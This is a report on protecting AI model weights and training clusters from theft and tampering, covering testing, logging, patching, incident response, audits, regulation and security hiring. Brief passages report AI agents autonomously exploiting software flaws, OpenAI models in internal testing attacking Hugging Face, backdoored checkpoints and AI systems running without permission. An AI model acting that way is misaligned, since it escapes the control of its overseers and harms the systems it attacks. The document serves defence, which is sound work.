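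Testers who start with no access may spend the whole exercise getting into the office network. The developer learns more by giving them something a real attacker could plausibly obtain, such as a researcher's laptop, a storage administrator's account or control of one inference server. Only two or three managers should know the date, because staff watch more closely when they expect an exercise. One of those managers must be able to stop the exercise at any time, and the rules should put real model weights and customers' text off limits.

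A failed attempt to break in shows only that those testers couldn't do it in the time they had. Two people working for three weeks have roughly the resources of an attacker in RAND's OC2 category, so their failure is weak evidence that a crime syndicate would fail. Repeated failures are also inconclusive. If each attempt had a 26 per cent chance of success, ten in a row would still fail about one time in twenty.

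### Weekly tests and measures

Full exercises are too expensive to run often. Between exercises, a program can try to send a harmless marked file out by every route the engineers know, including direct upload, the package mirror, the management network, the backup system and the model's answers. Every attempt should fail or raise an alarm. The program should run weekly and after each network change, because a firewall exception made for one supplier can open a route for everyone.

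The egress limit needs its own test, with many machines sending at once. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on each enclave's bandwidth that still works when other protections fail. Engineers can check this by switching off the software limits in a test enclave and measuring how fast a dummy file leaves it.

A few measures show whether the defences are improving, though each can mislead:

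| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the attackers' first action until a person reads an alert about it | The median hides the slowest cases |
| Time to containment | From that alert until the attackers can no longer move data | Staff may have known about the exercise |
| Share of weight reads with a recorded reason | Match the key service's decryptions to approved requests | A reason such as "debugging" fits almost anything |
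| Share of weight copies in the register | Search the storage systems and compare | The search misses systems that nobody has listed |
| Alarms per analyst per day | Divide the day's alarms by the staff on duty | The figure also falls when someone turns off a noisy detector |

The developer should compare its detection time with the time a theft would take. At 4 megabytes a second, the 144-gigabyte copy takes ten hours to transfer out. If the median detection time is six hours, half of the cases take longer and some may take days, so a theft could finish before anyone detects it. Similarly, if staff read weights 2,000 times a week and 99 per cent of reads have a reason, 20 reads a week don't. Any of those could be a theft, so somebody has to follow up each one.

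### What to log

An investigator must be able to reconstruct who did what to the weights. This requires records of logins, approvals, decryptions, changes to permissions and firmware, connections between zones, and every job run, including the hash of its code. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend monitoring how programs inside the cluster communicate, which can reveal an intruder moving from machine to machine.

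The main difficulty with logging is the volume of data. If 2,000 machines each recorded 1,000 events a second at 200 bytes per event, they would produce about 35 terabytes of logs a day. Model weights may be decrypted only a few thousand times a day, so the developer can keep every record of those events for years. For busier sources, it can keep per-minute totals, and full records only for the period around an alarm.

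Some activity, such as RDMA transfers, leaves no record in the machine's operating system, so engineers must rely on counters in the network cards and switches. If machines' clocks differ by even a few seconds, events can appear in the wrong order. An intruder with administrator rights can delete a machine's logs, so each machine should immediately send them to a store where the cluster's administrators can add records but not remove them. An alarm should go off when a machine stops sending logs, although in a large cluster the usual cause will be a crash.

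The developer also has to decide how long to keep the logs. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident about seven months later. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would no longer have had any from the time of the incident.

### Telling sabotage from a fault

Hardware failures make sabotage easier to hide. If a cluster has one failure an hour, the high end of what Guo and Tomlinson describe, an eight-week training run will have 1,344. A saboteur who caused one more each day would raise the total by only 4 per cent.

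Engineers are more likely to find sabotage by looking for patterns. They can check whether failures keep occurring on machines used by the same account, or whether parts that failed in the cluster pass every bench test. They can also pick one failure in 50 at random and investigate it fully, including the firmware. Over the eight weeks, they would investigate about 27 failures, with roughly a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the saboteur's 56, though they would still have to recognise it as sabotage.

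Silent data corruption is harder to spot because the system keeps running. Guo and Tomlinson explain that many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests and later return wrong answers to some calculations. If one chip computes a wrong gradient, the fabric combines it with the gradients from the other chips, and every machine applies the same wrong update. The machines' copies of the weights still match, so comparing them does not reveal the error. Comparing them does help if the error happens later, when one machine applies a correct update wrongly.

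Several checks for faulty chips also help against sabotage:

- Engineers can repeat a small share of training steps on other machines and compare the results. Repeating one step in 1,000 adds about 0.1 per cent to the computing cost. It will probably catch a chip that is often wrong, but not one false gradient in a single step.
- Between jobs, each accelerator can do a calculation with a known answer. This finds broken chips, but malicious firmware could behave well during the test.
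- Software can watch the model's error and the size of its gradients for sudden jumps. A careful saboteur would keep changes small.
- The signed hashes that show whether anyone has altered a checkpoint also reveal accidental damage to the file.

Google combines software checks, hardware screening and redundancy, according to Guo and Tomlinson. To make such checks useful against an attacker, the developer should choose unpredictably which steps to repeat, and run the comparison on machines with different administrators. The developer also needs to measure normal rounding differences first, or machines that haven't been tampered with will fail the check.

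### Less time to install fixes

Attackers can locate the flaw that a published security fix repairs by comparing the old code with the new, and AI has made this comparison faster. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes a server on which a group of AI agents studied software updates, worked out which flaws the updates fixed and wrote attacks on systems that had not yet installed them. Google said this was the first attack it had observed in which an AI system found and exploited flaws without human help.

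Attackers sometimes don't need to see the fix to find a flaw. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw secret until they can publish a repair. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw when he had only a rough idea of what it concerned. According to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*, an attacker tried to use newly discovered flaws in PHP, a language behind much of the web, in October 2026, four days before the official fix.

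Estimates of the average time from disclosure to attack vary widely. The Costa Rica News cites industry reports of a fall from 63 days in 2018 to seven or fewer in 2025. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) cites a public tracker's figure of under 20 hours, but links to an argument that the figure may be less relevant than it looks. Meanwhile, organisations' median time to finish installing a fix rose from 32 days to 43.

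Google's count of monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 flaws in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers used 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Automated numbering inflates the disclosure figures, as ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* points out, so the number of exploited flaws is better evidence of the danger. Google attributes most of the growth in exploited flaws to ones that were already public, and suggests AI as a possible reason.

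Only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were known to have been used in attacks, so a developer that treats every flaw as an emergency will waste most of its effort. Google counted 212 flaws in inference and serving software in the first eight months of the year, some of which could let an attacker extract checkpoints. But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that attackers had used only a handful of the more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software, and that Google had not seen them use any flaw in AI infrastructure before it was disclosed.

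In June 2026 CISA gave US civilian agencies a method for deciding how urgently to fix a software flaw. The deadline depends on whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. For the worst combinations, agencies must fix the flaw, disable the software or take it offline within three calendar days (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). The other deadlines are 14 days, 60 days and the next system upgrade (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*).

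CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1 per cent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes a former CISA official who doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the deadline. The directive doesn't bind AI companies, but its four questions suit them well with one change. A flaw on an internal machine that can read model weights should count as urgent even if the machine isn't exposed to the internet.

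### Patching during a long run

A serving system is easier to update. The operator stops sending new requests to a few servers, waits for them to finish their current answers, updates them and puts them back into service. If the operator updates 5 per cent of the servers at a time and each round takes half an hour, updating the whole fleet takes ten hours.

For a training cluster, engineers can proceed as follows:

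1. On the first day, they block the route to the flaw, for example by closing a network port or turning off the affected feature.
2. They install the fix on spare machines and run a short training job to check speed and results.
3. They exchange updated spares for running machines, a few at a time, and update the machines they have removed.
4. If old and new versions can't work together, they save a checkpoint, stop the run once and update everything.

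At the Olmo team's price, stopping 1,024 chips for two hours costs about $4,100, which is little to pay for closing a serious security hole. The same stop on 100,000 chips would cost about $400,000, so at that scale it is worth preparing more thoroughly to swap machines out gradually instead.

Fixing a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. CISA therefore requires agencies to look for signs of a break-in when they fix the worst flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Engineers should copy a suspect machine's memory and logs before updating it, because a restart can destroy the evidence.

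### The first day after a suspected theft

Suppose that at two in the morning an alarm shows that an inference server has sent out 40 gigabytes more than its customers' answers can explain. The model takes up one terabyte. The team has six decisions to make that day:

1. **Whether to cut the connection.** Watching the intruder for longer might reveal other machines they control, but the developer can't get back whatever leaves in the meantime. The person on duty should block outbound traffic and revoke the credentials involved. NIST's catalogue, as Thiergart and colleagues quote it, tells organisations to consider the risk of two-person rules where safety depends on an immediate response. One person should therefore be able to cut access, while restoring it should take two.
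2. **What evidence to save.** The team needs the server's memory, its network records and the key service's log before anyone restarts anything.
3. **Whether the thief can read the data.** If encrypted files left and the thief never obtained the key, the developer can re-encrypt its own copies and destroy the old key. An inference server holds readable weights, so here the team should assume the worst.
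4. **How much may be missing.** Forty gigabytes is less than a third of the compressed copy, so the thief may not have a working model. The team has to search older records and every other server before relying on that.
5. **Whom to tell.** The list may include the company's leaders, lawyers, the police, the cloud provider and regulators. If the suspect might be an employee, the group should be small at first. The SL5 draft asks for a standing team from security, personnel and legal departments that can suspend a person's access.
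6. **What else to stop.** Work on the next model should leave any system the intruder may have reached until engineers have checked it.

None of this recovers the weights. If someone has stolen a full copy, the developer has to plan for somebody running the model without its safeguards. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, this could mean warning the makers of widely used software within days, even though the warning would reveal the theft. The developer can delay a public announcement while it closes the route used for the theft, but people who need to protect themselves shouldn't have to wait for a complete investigation.

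### The first day after suspected tampering

If a training run crashes and the latest checkpoint doesn't match its signed hash when the software tries to resume, the team should first turn off automatic deletion of old checkpoints, because the one it needs may be deleted next. The run stays paused, which costs about $49,000 a day for 1,024 chips.

The team then tries to rule out a fault by reading the file again and checking a second copy. If the second copy matches the hash, the cause is probably a damaged disk, but someone should still check who wrote to the first copy. If both copies are wrong in the same way, tampering or a fault in the software that saved them is more likely.

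Next the team has to choose a checkpoint to return to. The newest one with a valid signature may not be safe, because an intruder who controlled the training job could have altered the weights before the system signed them. Investigators should find the earliest sign of the intruder in the logs and choose a checkpoint saved before then. They can test it by repeating an hour of training from it, with the recorded data, code and settings, and comparing the result with the next saved checkpoint. Small rounding differences are normal, but if the differences are large, the team should go back to an earlier checkpoint.

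By the end of the day, the team should also have a list of everything made from the suspect checkpoints, including fine-tuned versions and models already serving customers. Withdrawing a released model on suspicion is expensive, but if an older model can replace it, the developer should probably switch to the older one until the investigation ends, because ordinary tests may not find a backdoor.

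Returning to a checkpoint from three days earlier would waste about $147,000 of computing at the Olmo team's price. If the developer never recorded its checkpoints' history, it can't tell which ones are clean, and must either restart the $2.75 million project or use a model it can't vouch for.

### Four ways to organise outside checks

Customers and governments can't see any of these tests or records unless somebody gives them access. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. From these they developed four approaches for AI:

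| Approach | Who is in charge | How outsiders check | Penalty for failing | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules set by law | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Audits, inspections, break-in tests by the government, whistleblowers' reports | Graduated penalties, up to suspension | High |
| Approval for federal use | The agency that already approves cloud services | Audits by outside assessors, scans for flaws | Loss of the approval | Medium |
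| Industry certificate | A group of companies | Audits by outside assessors, scans for flaws | Loss of the certificate, with public notice | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Only what the company agrees to | None | Low |

The last column gives the team's judgement of systems that don't exist yet. It also rates the burden on companies, which is heaviest for the rules set by law. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one approach, because the choice depends on how dangerous one expects stolen or misused models to be. An organisation worried about attacks by states has a good reason to prefer the first approach, because it is the only one in which the government itself must try to break in, and companies can't opt out of it. The industry certificate draws on practical knowledge, but companies that write their own rules may make them too easy to meet.

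### Requests from the EU and a law in Illinois

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models that could cause large-scale harm to protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyber threats and to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

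One set of requests covered security (including physical and human threats to models), outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the responsible commissioner confirmed the subjects but didn't name the recipients. Some reports apply the figure of 30 to the security requests, but Mondaq's account suggests that the number of companies asked about security is not public.

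By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. A reply is only the company's own description of its security. According to Mondaq, false answers can lead to fines, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient. But evaluating a model doesn't test the access controls or logs for its weights.

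Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that the Act has a larger gap, because its duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the market. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing. The gap also matters for theft, since a laboratory's most valuable weights often belong to a model it hasn't released.

According to Huxiu, Illinois's AI safety law goes further in one respect because it also covers development, and although its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, an annual third-party audit gives outsiders an indirect check on what happens before release. How much the audit finds will depend on what the auditor is allowed to test. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own plan will approve a company that followed a weak one.

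### What an audit can establish

An auditor can confirm that a control existed and worked on the occasions tested. They can pick reads of the model weights at random and ask for the reason for each, try to restore an old checkpoint, or watch a red team work. If an auditor checks 25 reads and finds a reason for every one, as many as 11 per cent of all reads could still lack one, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 checks that all find a reason, which software can do if the records are in order.

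An audit can't prove that nobody has already stolen the weights, because a successful thief may have left no trace in the records. It also can't show that an attack by a state would fail, since no auditor has a state's budget or secret tools. It can easily miss a copy of the weights on a system the company forgot to list. Its findings also go out of date quickly in a cluster that changes every week. Guo and Tomlinson suggest building systems that continuously report on their own compliance, which would help keep the findings current but would still depend on trustworthy sensors.

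A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, so a regulator or customer should ask who selected the auditor, which systems were excluded and whether any tests were unannounced. An auditor with enough access to test these systems thoroughly will learn where the weights are and which defences are weak. The auditor's notes would be valuable to a spy, so the developer has to protect them and vet the auditor as carefully as its own staff.

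## Which specialists are needed and which are scarce

Building these controls, running the tests and answering the auditor's questions takes at least ten specialisms, and few engineers know more than two or three of them well. A specialism is scarce if employers who offer the going rate still can't fill its jobs within a reasonable time. Nobody publishes data on this for AI security, so the available evidence is counts of job advertisements, surveys, estimates of how many people do the work, and the experience required and pay offered in developers' own advertisements.

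### A weak market that still has shortages

US employers advertised 235,786 cybersecurity jobs from January to September 2026, according to *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) by CyberSN, a staffing firm that sorts advertisements by the work they describe. That was 26.4 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest total in the four years the firm has tracked. But 2025 was an unusually strong year. The fall since 2024 is only about 4 per cent, according to Zorz's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026).

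Advertisements for some specialisms changed much more than the total. Zorz reports that those for AI security engineers more than tripled to about 2,400, while those for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, fell by nearly half. The AI jobs are only about 1 per cent of the market, and many may have little to do with protecting weights or clusters, since 80,000 Hours notes that many jobs in "AI security" are closer to conventional security with AI tools. A count of advertisements also doesn't show how long the jobs stayed unfilled.

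Surveys find the same mixture of cuts and shortages. ISC2, a membership organisation that certifies security professionals, surveyed 16,029 people for its 2025 workforce study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities*. Over the previous year, 39 per cent had seen security hiring freezes at their organisations and 24 per cent had seen security layoffs. Yet 59 per cent reported critical or significant skills needs in their teams, up from 44 per cent in 2024.

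ISC2 used to estimate the "workforce gap", the difference between the number of security staff organisations said they needed and the number at work. It left the estimate out of this study because respondents now rank a lack of skills above a lack of staff, so any ISC2 gap figure comes from an older edition. Limited budgets also explain some of the reported shortage. When ISC2 asked about causes, 30 per cent said their organisations couldn't find people with the right skills, 29 per cent said they lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 10 per cent said they could find the people but not afford them.

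SANS Institute's *SANS Research* (2026) reports a similar result from almost 1,000 respondents. Sixty per cent said that not having the right staff was a bigger problem than not having enough, and 40 per cent said the opposite. Respondents had to choose one, so the result doesn't show how serious either problem was. SANS also sells training, so it could benefit from a finding that organisations lack the right skills. Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026) reports from the same survey that experienced people are the hardest to recruit and senior posts take the longest to fill.

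A weak job market and a shortage can coexist because security workers can't easily replace each other. An analyst who loses a job reviewing alarms at a retailer can't audit server firmware next month. Workers also need years to become senior, so the number with eight years' experience today depends on how many started around 2018. A hiring freeze now reduces the number who will have that much experience in 2034.

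The weak job market helps AI developers in one way, by making experienced cloud security staff available to hire. In the ISC2 study, 33 per cent of respondents in cloud services reported security layoffs, one of the highest rates of any sector. Some of those laid off will have secured very large computer systems, which is the closest ordinary experience to securing a training cluster.

### How many people do the work

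The most specific estimate comes from Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, she estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced a group of security problems connected with extreme risks from AI. Many worked on them only part of the time, so she puts the total at perhaps 40 to 60 full-time equivalents. She listed the organisations involved and estimated how many people at each had contributed:

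| Problem | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Protecting weights and algorithms from theft | 30–40 |
| Protecting models from tampering | 30–50 |
| Controlling who may use or run a model | 2–10 |
| Verifying what a data centre is computing | 20–30 |
| Using AI agents safely when nobody can fully trust them | 5–15 |
| Preventing and detecting AI systems that run without permission | 1–5 |

The ranges add up to between 88 and 150 people, with a midpoint of 119, so her total is the middle of a wide range. She calls the study relatively shallow and says she probably missed independent and unpublished work. That omission is large for security engineering, because developers' own security teams do much of the work and rarely publish it.

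The count also depends on who is counted. MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, says the SL5 project alone brought together more than 100 security specialists, while Chaver counts 30 to 40 people for the whole problem of theft. The figures needn't conflict, since 100 advisers who each attend a few meetings may do only as much work as a few full-time staff.

Even an exact count of specialists would not show how scarce they are, because scarcity also depends on how many jobs exist. Chaver finds that, outside the AI developers, organisations that could build and test solutions often do not exist. This suggests a shortage of employers as well as engineers.

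80,000 Hours says the field is short of people in every area. It says the shortage is most acute in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and among people who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of machine learning, but it gives no numbers. 80,000 Hours advises people to enter the field and Coefficient Giving funds those who want to, so both have a reason to emphasise the need. In Chaver's favour, she also names areas that are already relatively well funded and staffed, such as red teaming AI models and testing their hacking abilities.

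Reports of a shortage go back to at least 2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organisation had been trying to hire a full-time security expert since February 2018 without success. Security professionals told them it was a "seller's market", but they also gave reasons specific to their organisation: the job was unusual, it offered less prestige than one at a large technology company, and they knew too little about security to judge candidates easily. They estimated demand for such experts in work on catastrophic risks, including biological ones, at about 3 to 15 people, and thought it more likely than not that demand would pass 25 within ten years. Chaver's estimate suggests the field has already passed that figure, although she counted people working in the field, while they forecast the number of jobs.

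### What developers ask for and pay

Developers' job advertisements are better evidence of what the work requires. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) calls for at least eight years of software engineering with deep security expertise, and the job covers logins, encryption, build systems and the clusters. Anthropic also advertises two hardware security jobs. *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) involves finding flaws in firmware and start-up code, and *Platform Hardware Security* involves designing that firmware and code. For both, the company prefers eight years' experience, including five on firmware and similar low-level systems.

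OpenAI's *Principal Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* role covers everything from firmware to the storage of model weights, and OpenAI asks for experience of securing data centres "from construction to multi-tenant use". Other job sites carry copies of two more adverts. Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* role involves building trial research environments under extreme isolation, and OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Hardware* advert appeared in October 2025.

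| Employer and job | Experience | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, software security | At least 8 years | $405,000–485,000 |
| Anthropic, offensive hardware security | 8 years preferred | $320,000–405,000 |
| Anthropic, platform hardware security | 8 years preferred | $405,000 |
| Anthropic, security research and prototypes | At least 7 years | $320,000–405,000 |
| OpenAI, infrastructure security | A record of leading large projects | $347,000–490,000, plus equity |
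| OpenAI, offensive hardware security | Not given in the job site's summary | $325,000–490,000, plus equity |

High pay doesn't prove that security engineers are scarce, because these companies pay many kinds of engineers very well. A better test would be to compare what a company pays security engineers with what it pays other engineers of equal seniority, and to count how many days each job stayed open.

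One job advertisement is weak evidence that application security engineers are scarce. Anthropic first published *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) in January 2025 and still listed it 19 months later. Either the job is hard to fill or the company keeps one advertisement open to hire several people. The advertised pay has also risen. What appears to be an earlier copy on Anthropic's site offers $300,000 to $405,000, and a later copy offers $320,000 to $485,000. A shortage could explain the increase of about 20 per cent at the top of the range, but so could a decision to hire more senior people.

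Some security posts are for non-engineers. Anthropic has also advertised for a programme manager to turn the commitments in its safety policy into finished work such as hardened clusters.

### The specialisms compared

Nobody has published measurements of how long it takes to move from ordinary security into these jobs. The times in this table are rough estimates of how long someone with at least five years in the ordinary version of the job would have to work beside AI engineers before needing little supervision.

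| Specialism | What carries over | What to learn | Time | Evidence of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster and cloud security | Most of it | Job schedulers, fast networks, how training runs fail | 3–6 months | Fair. 80,000 Hours names it and both developers advertise senior posts |
| Software supply chain | Most of it | Model files, data records, how researchers work | 2–4 months | Weak. No separate count for AI |
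| Hardware and firmware | Most firmware skills, fewer chip skills | Accelerators, their memory and their attestation | 6–12 months | The best of the ten. 80,000 Hours, Chaver and several advertisements agree |
| Cryptography | Nearly all of it | Confidential computing, releasing keys to verified chips | 3–6 months | Weak. CyberSN found 72 per cent more advertisements in one quarter, but marks this as a one-month spike |
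| Network security | Firewalls and routing | RDMA, fabric partitions, egress limits | 3–6 months | Weak. Developers usually fold it into infrastructure jobs |
| Detection and response | Methods of investigation | Normal access to weights, hardware faults, agents' transcripts | 3–6 months | Mixed. Anthropic wants 7 years for one such post, but SANS Institute found employers cutting analysts |
| State-level offensive testing | Little from ordinary testing, most from intelligence work | Clusters, accelerators, AI agents | 3–6 months for a former intelligence operator, years for others | Indirect. Chaver says organisations need it, but nobody counts these people publicly |
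| Personnel security | Most of it, from defence or intelligence | Private employers' legal limits, research culture | 3–6 months | None found, though the Institute for Security and Technology lists a working group on it |
| Formal verification | The mathematics and tools | Which parts of an AI system are small enough to prove correct | 6–12 months | Weak. Chaver calls these experts useful, but not a main bottleneck |
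| Standards writing | Drafting and audit | Which controls work in a real cluster | 3–6 months | Fair. Chaver names it as a bottleneck |

The case for a shortage of hardware specialists is the most convincing because the developers' hiring supports what the two promoters, Chaver and 80,000 Hours, say. The promoters' agreement with each other is weaker evidence than it seems, because they belong to the same small community and may have heard about the shortage from the same people.

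"Verification" has two meanings in this field. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. When 80,000 Hours lists an acute shortage in verification, it mostly means checking what other people's chips are computing, for example to enforce a treaty. Experts in formal verification could contribute to that work, but hardware security and cryptography are at least as important to it.

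Employers are advertising fewer jobs for penetration testers, so more testers are available to attack a company's website or office network. This can help a developer aiming for SL3. A developer aiming for SL5 still faces a shortage, because very few of these testers have ever tampered with a shipment of servers or spent a year undetected inside a defended network. Most people with that experience gained it in a government agency and can't discuss it.

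### Who learns faster

80,000 Hours claims that security engineers will learn AI more easily than AI specialists will learn security. It argues that the AI part is mostly conceptual, so people can teach it to themselves, while learning to look at a system as an attacker would takes time and practice.

Employers hire as if this were true. Anthropic requires no machine-learning experience for its software security job, and both of its hardware job advertisements list AI infrastructure security work last among the preferred qualifications. For a fellowship on SL5, MATS requires at least three years of experience in security, infrastructure engineering or a similar field, and prefers but does not require AI research experience.

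This shows whom employers choose but not how fast candidates learn. An AI company already has hundreds of people who understand machine learning and can explain it to a new colleague, so it has reason to hire for security experience even if security engineers and machine learning engineers would learn each other's field equally fast.

Whether the claim holds also depends on the job. A firmware auditor needs to know what a training cluster does and what would slow it down, and can probably learn that in weeks. Someone who has to judge whether a poisoning experiment applies to a much larger model, or set the false-alarm rate for a system that looks for weights hidden in answers, needs a knowledge of statistics and experience training models. A good security engineer may need a year or more to gain both. For such jobs, a machine-learning engineer with an interest in security could be the better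 choice.

"AI people" is also too broad a group. A researcher who writes Python but has never managed a server would have a lot to learn before securing one. An engineer who has run training clusters for five years already knows Linux, schedulers and fast networks, and may learn to secure clusters as quickly as a bank's security engineer learns how clusters work. Chaver lists people with deep experience of AI infrastructure and hardware among the main bottlenecks.

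A large developer could test the claim by putting ten engineers from each background on the same team for six months, then asking them all to find flaws that a colleague planted in a test cluster. Until someone does this, the claim seems right for firmware, identity systems and investigations, doubtful for clusters, and probably wrong for training data and model outputs.

Applicants may overestimate employers' demand for AI skills. In ISC2's 2025 study, 44 per cent of professionals thought these skills were in high demand, but only 27 per cent of hiring managers were prioritising them, slightly fewer than the 29 per cent who were prioritising cloud security.

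### Security clearances

A security clearance is permission to see classified information, which a government grants after investigating the person. 80,000 Hours advises people to work where they could obtain one, because a clearance keeps important options open. A cleared employee can receive classified warnings about foreign intelligence services and help the company act on them. People who have held clearances are also more likely to have built secure rooms or to know from experience how a state plans a theft.

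Most of the work doesn't need a security clearance. The full job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI for software, hardware and infrastructure security don't mention one. In the United States, an agency or approved contractor has to sponsor anyone seeking a clearance, and the government rarely clears foreign citizens. A company that required clearances throughout its security team would exclude many good engineers and wait months for others to start.

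A reasonable plan is to have two or three people with security clearances, including the head of security, and to keep the other jobs open to everyone who passes the company's own checks. But if the cleared staff learn of a threat and aren't allowed to explain it, their colleagues have to change a system without knowing why. The company should ask the government for a version of each warning that it can share with the engineers who have to act on it.

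### Retraining and fellowships

Retraining existing staff is probably the quickest way to fill the less specialised jobs, because an engineer from a product team already knows the company's software and has been vetted. In ISC2's 2025 study, 22 per cent of respondents said their organisations cross-trained people from outside security to make up for missing skills.

Time limits security training more than money does. In a June release, ISC2 (2026) reported on a survey of 995 security team leaders in six countries. Training budgets had risen for 73 per cent of them, and 98 per cent allowed staff to train during working hours, yet 53 per cent named time as the main barrier. Most also said their training was effective, but they were judging programmes they helped to run.

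The scarcest resource is the time of the senior engineers who have to teach. If each trainee takes up one day of a senior engineer's week, five senior engineers could train 15 people at once, but the company would lose the equivalent of three senior engineers' work. A company that moves a large group into security at once may therefore become less secure for a few months. It should start the trainees on work that resembles their old jobs, such as build systems, short-lived credentials and the gateway that receives customers' requests. Firmware and offensive testing are poor choices for people who need to switch quickly.

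Fellowships mostly help already skilled people change direction. The MATS fellowship on SL5 is for engineers who have led a successful project. Fellows help with a prototype data centre, including physical tests of its components. MATS prefers people who have worked on secure rooms or shielding against stray signals. The fellowship is meant to produce founders and project leaders. If it works, it will ease the shortage of employers that Chaver describes, but it will add few people with firmware experience.

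80,000 Hours also recommends week-long bootcamps, research fellowships from Anthropic and the careers organisation Heron, and Coefficient Giving's grants for people changing careers. A bootcamp is long enough to learn the vocabulary and meet possible employers, but it would not prepare anyone to secure a cluster alone.

Beginners have a harder time finding work. CyberSN found that only 7.3 per cent of advertisements for people who run and monitor defences were at entry level, compared with 24.1 per cent in governance, risk and compliance. A beginner could start in compliance, learn what auditors look for and then move towards standards writing or engineering. However, Help Net Security reports that few employers have well-defined career paths, which makes such moves harder. In October 2026, ISC2 started a coalition to map future careers in AI security (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI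 Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*), but it is too early to expect results.

### Whether AI tools will relieve the shortage

In the SANS survey, 49 per cent of organisations reported that AI tools had reduced manual analysis, but only 16 per cent had reduced headcount. Employers that had changed roles most often cut security analysts (32 per cent), followed by threat intelligence analysts (26 per cent) and incident responders (22 per cent). The tools are therefore reducing the need for specialists who were already easier to find.

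AI tools also create work for senior staff. In July, ISC2 (2026) published a survey of 856 security professionals who use AI. Over the past year, 63 per cent had spent more time checking its output, and 89 per cent had seen its recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. The second figure counts anyone who had seen this happen, so it does not measure how often the tools are wrong.

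Whether AI tools relieve a shortage of experts depends on how long the experts take to check the tools' output. Suppose a firmware review takes an expert 40 hours. If a tool does most of the review and she can check the result in 15 hours, she can complete almost three times as many reviews. If checking takes 35 hours, she can complete only about 14% more. AI also adds to the work by helping people find flaws.

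Developers still hire people for this work and expect them to use AI. Anthropic prefers hardware testers who have used language models to automate their assessments, and OpenAI wants a principal engineer who can solve security problems with models and agents. Some jobs will stay with people because a model can't X-ray a circuit board or interview an employee. Using a model to help secure the weight enclave also adds work, because somebody has to contain that model too.

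The greatest risk is to the supply of future experts. In the July survey, 56 per cent of respondents said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles and 53 per cent said it was creating new entry-level opportunities, so some must have agreed with both. These figures reflect opinions, not job counts. But if companies stop hiring junior analysts, they will have fewer people to promote in eight years. Better tools could make up for the shortage by then, though relying on that would be a large gamble. It would be safer to keep some junior posts and have the people in them check the tools' work under supervision.

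### The first ten hires

Consider a company of about 150 people that rents 1,024 accelerators, trains its own model and sells access to it over the internet. It wants to stop organised criminals and disgruntled employees but not a state's best spies. This is a reasonable order for its first ten security hires, with a second order for the case where it builds its own cluster:

| Hire | Rented cluster | Own cluster |
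|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of security who still does engineering | Head of security who has worked on a data-centre project |
| 2 | Cluster and cloud engineer | Hardware and firmware engineer |
| 3 | Identity and key engineer | Facility security specialist |
| 4 | Detection and response engineer | Cluster engineer |
| 5 | Software supply chain engineer | Identity and key engineer |
| 6 | Engineer for the serving system and abuse of it | Network engineer |
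| 7 | Second cluster engineer, who sits with the researchers | Detection and response engineer |
| 8 | Machine-learning engineer for data, checkpoints and agents | Software supply chain engineer |
| 9 | Second detection and response engineer | Engineer for the serving system and abuse of it |
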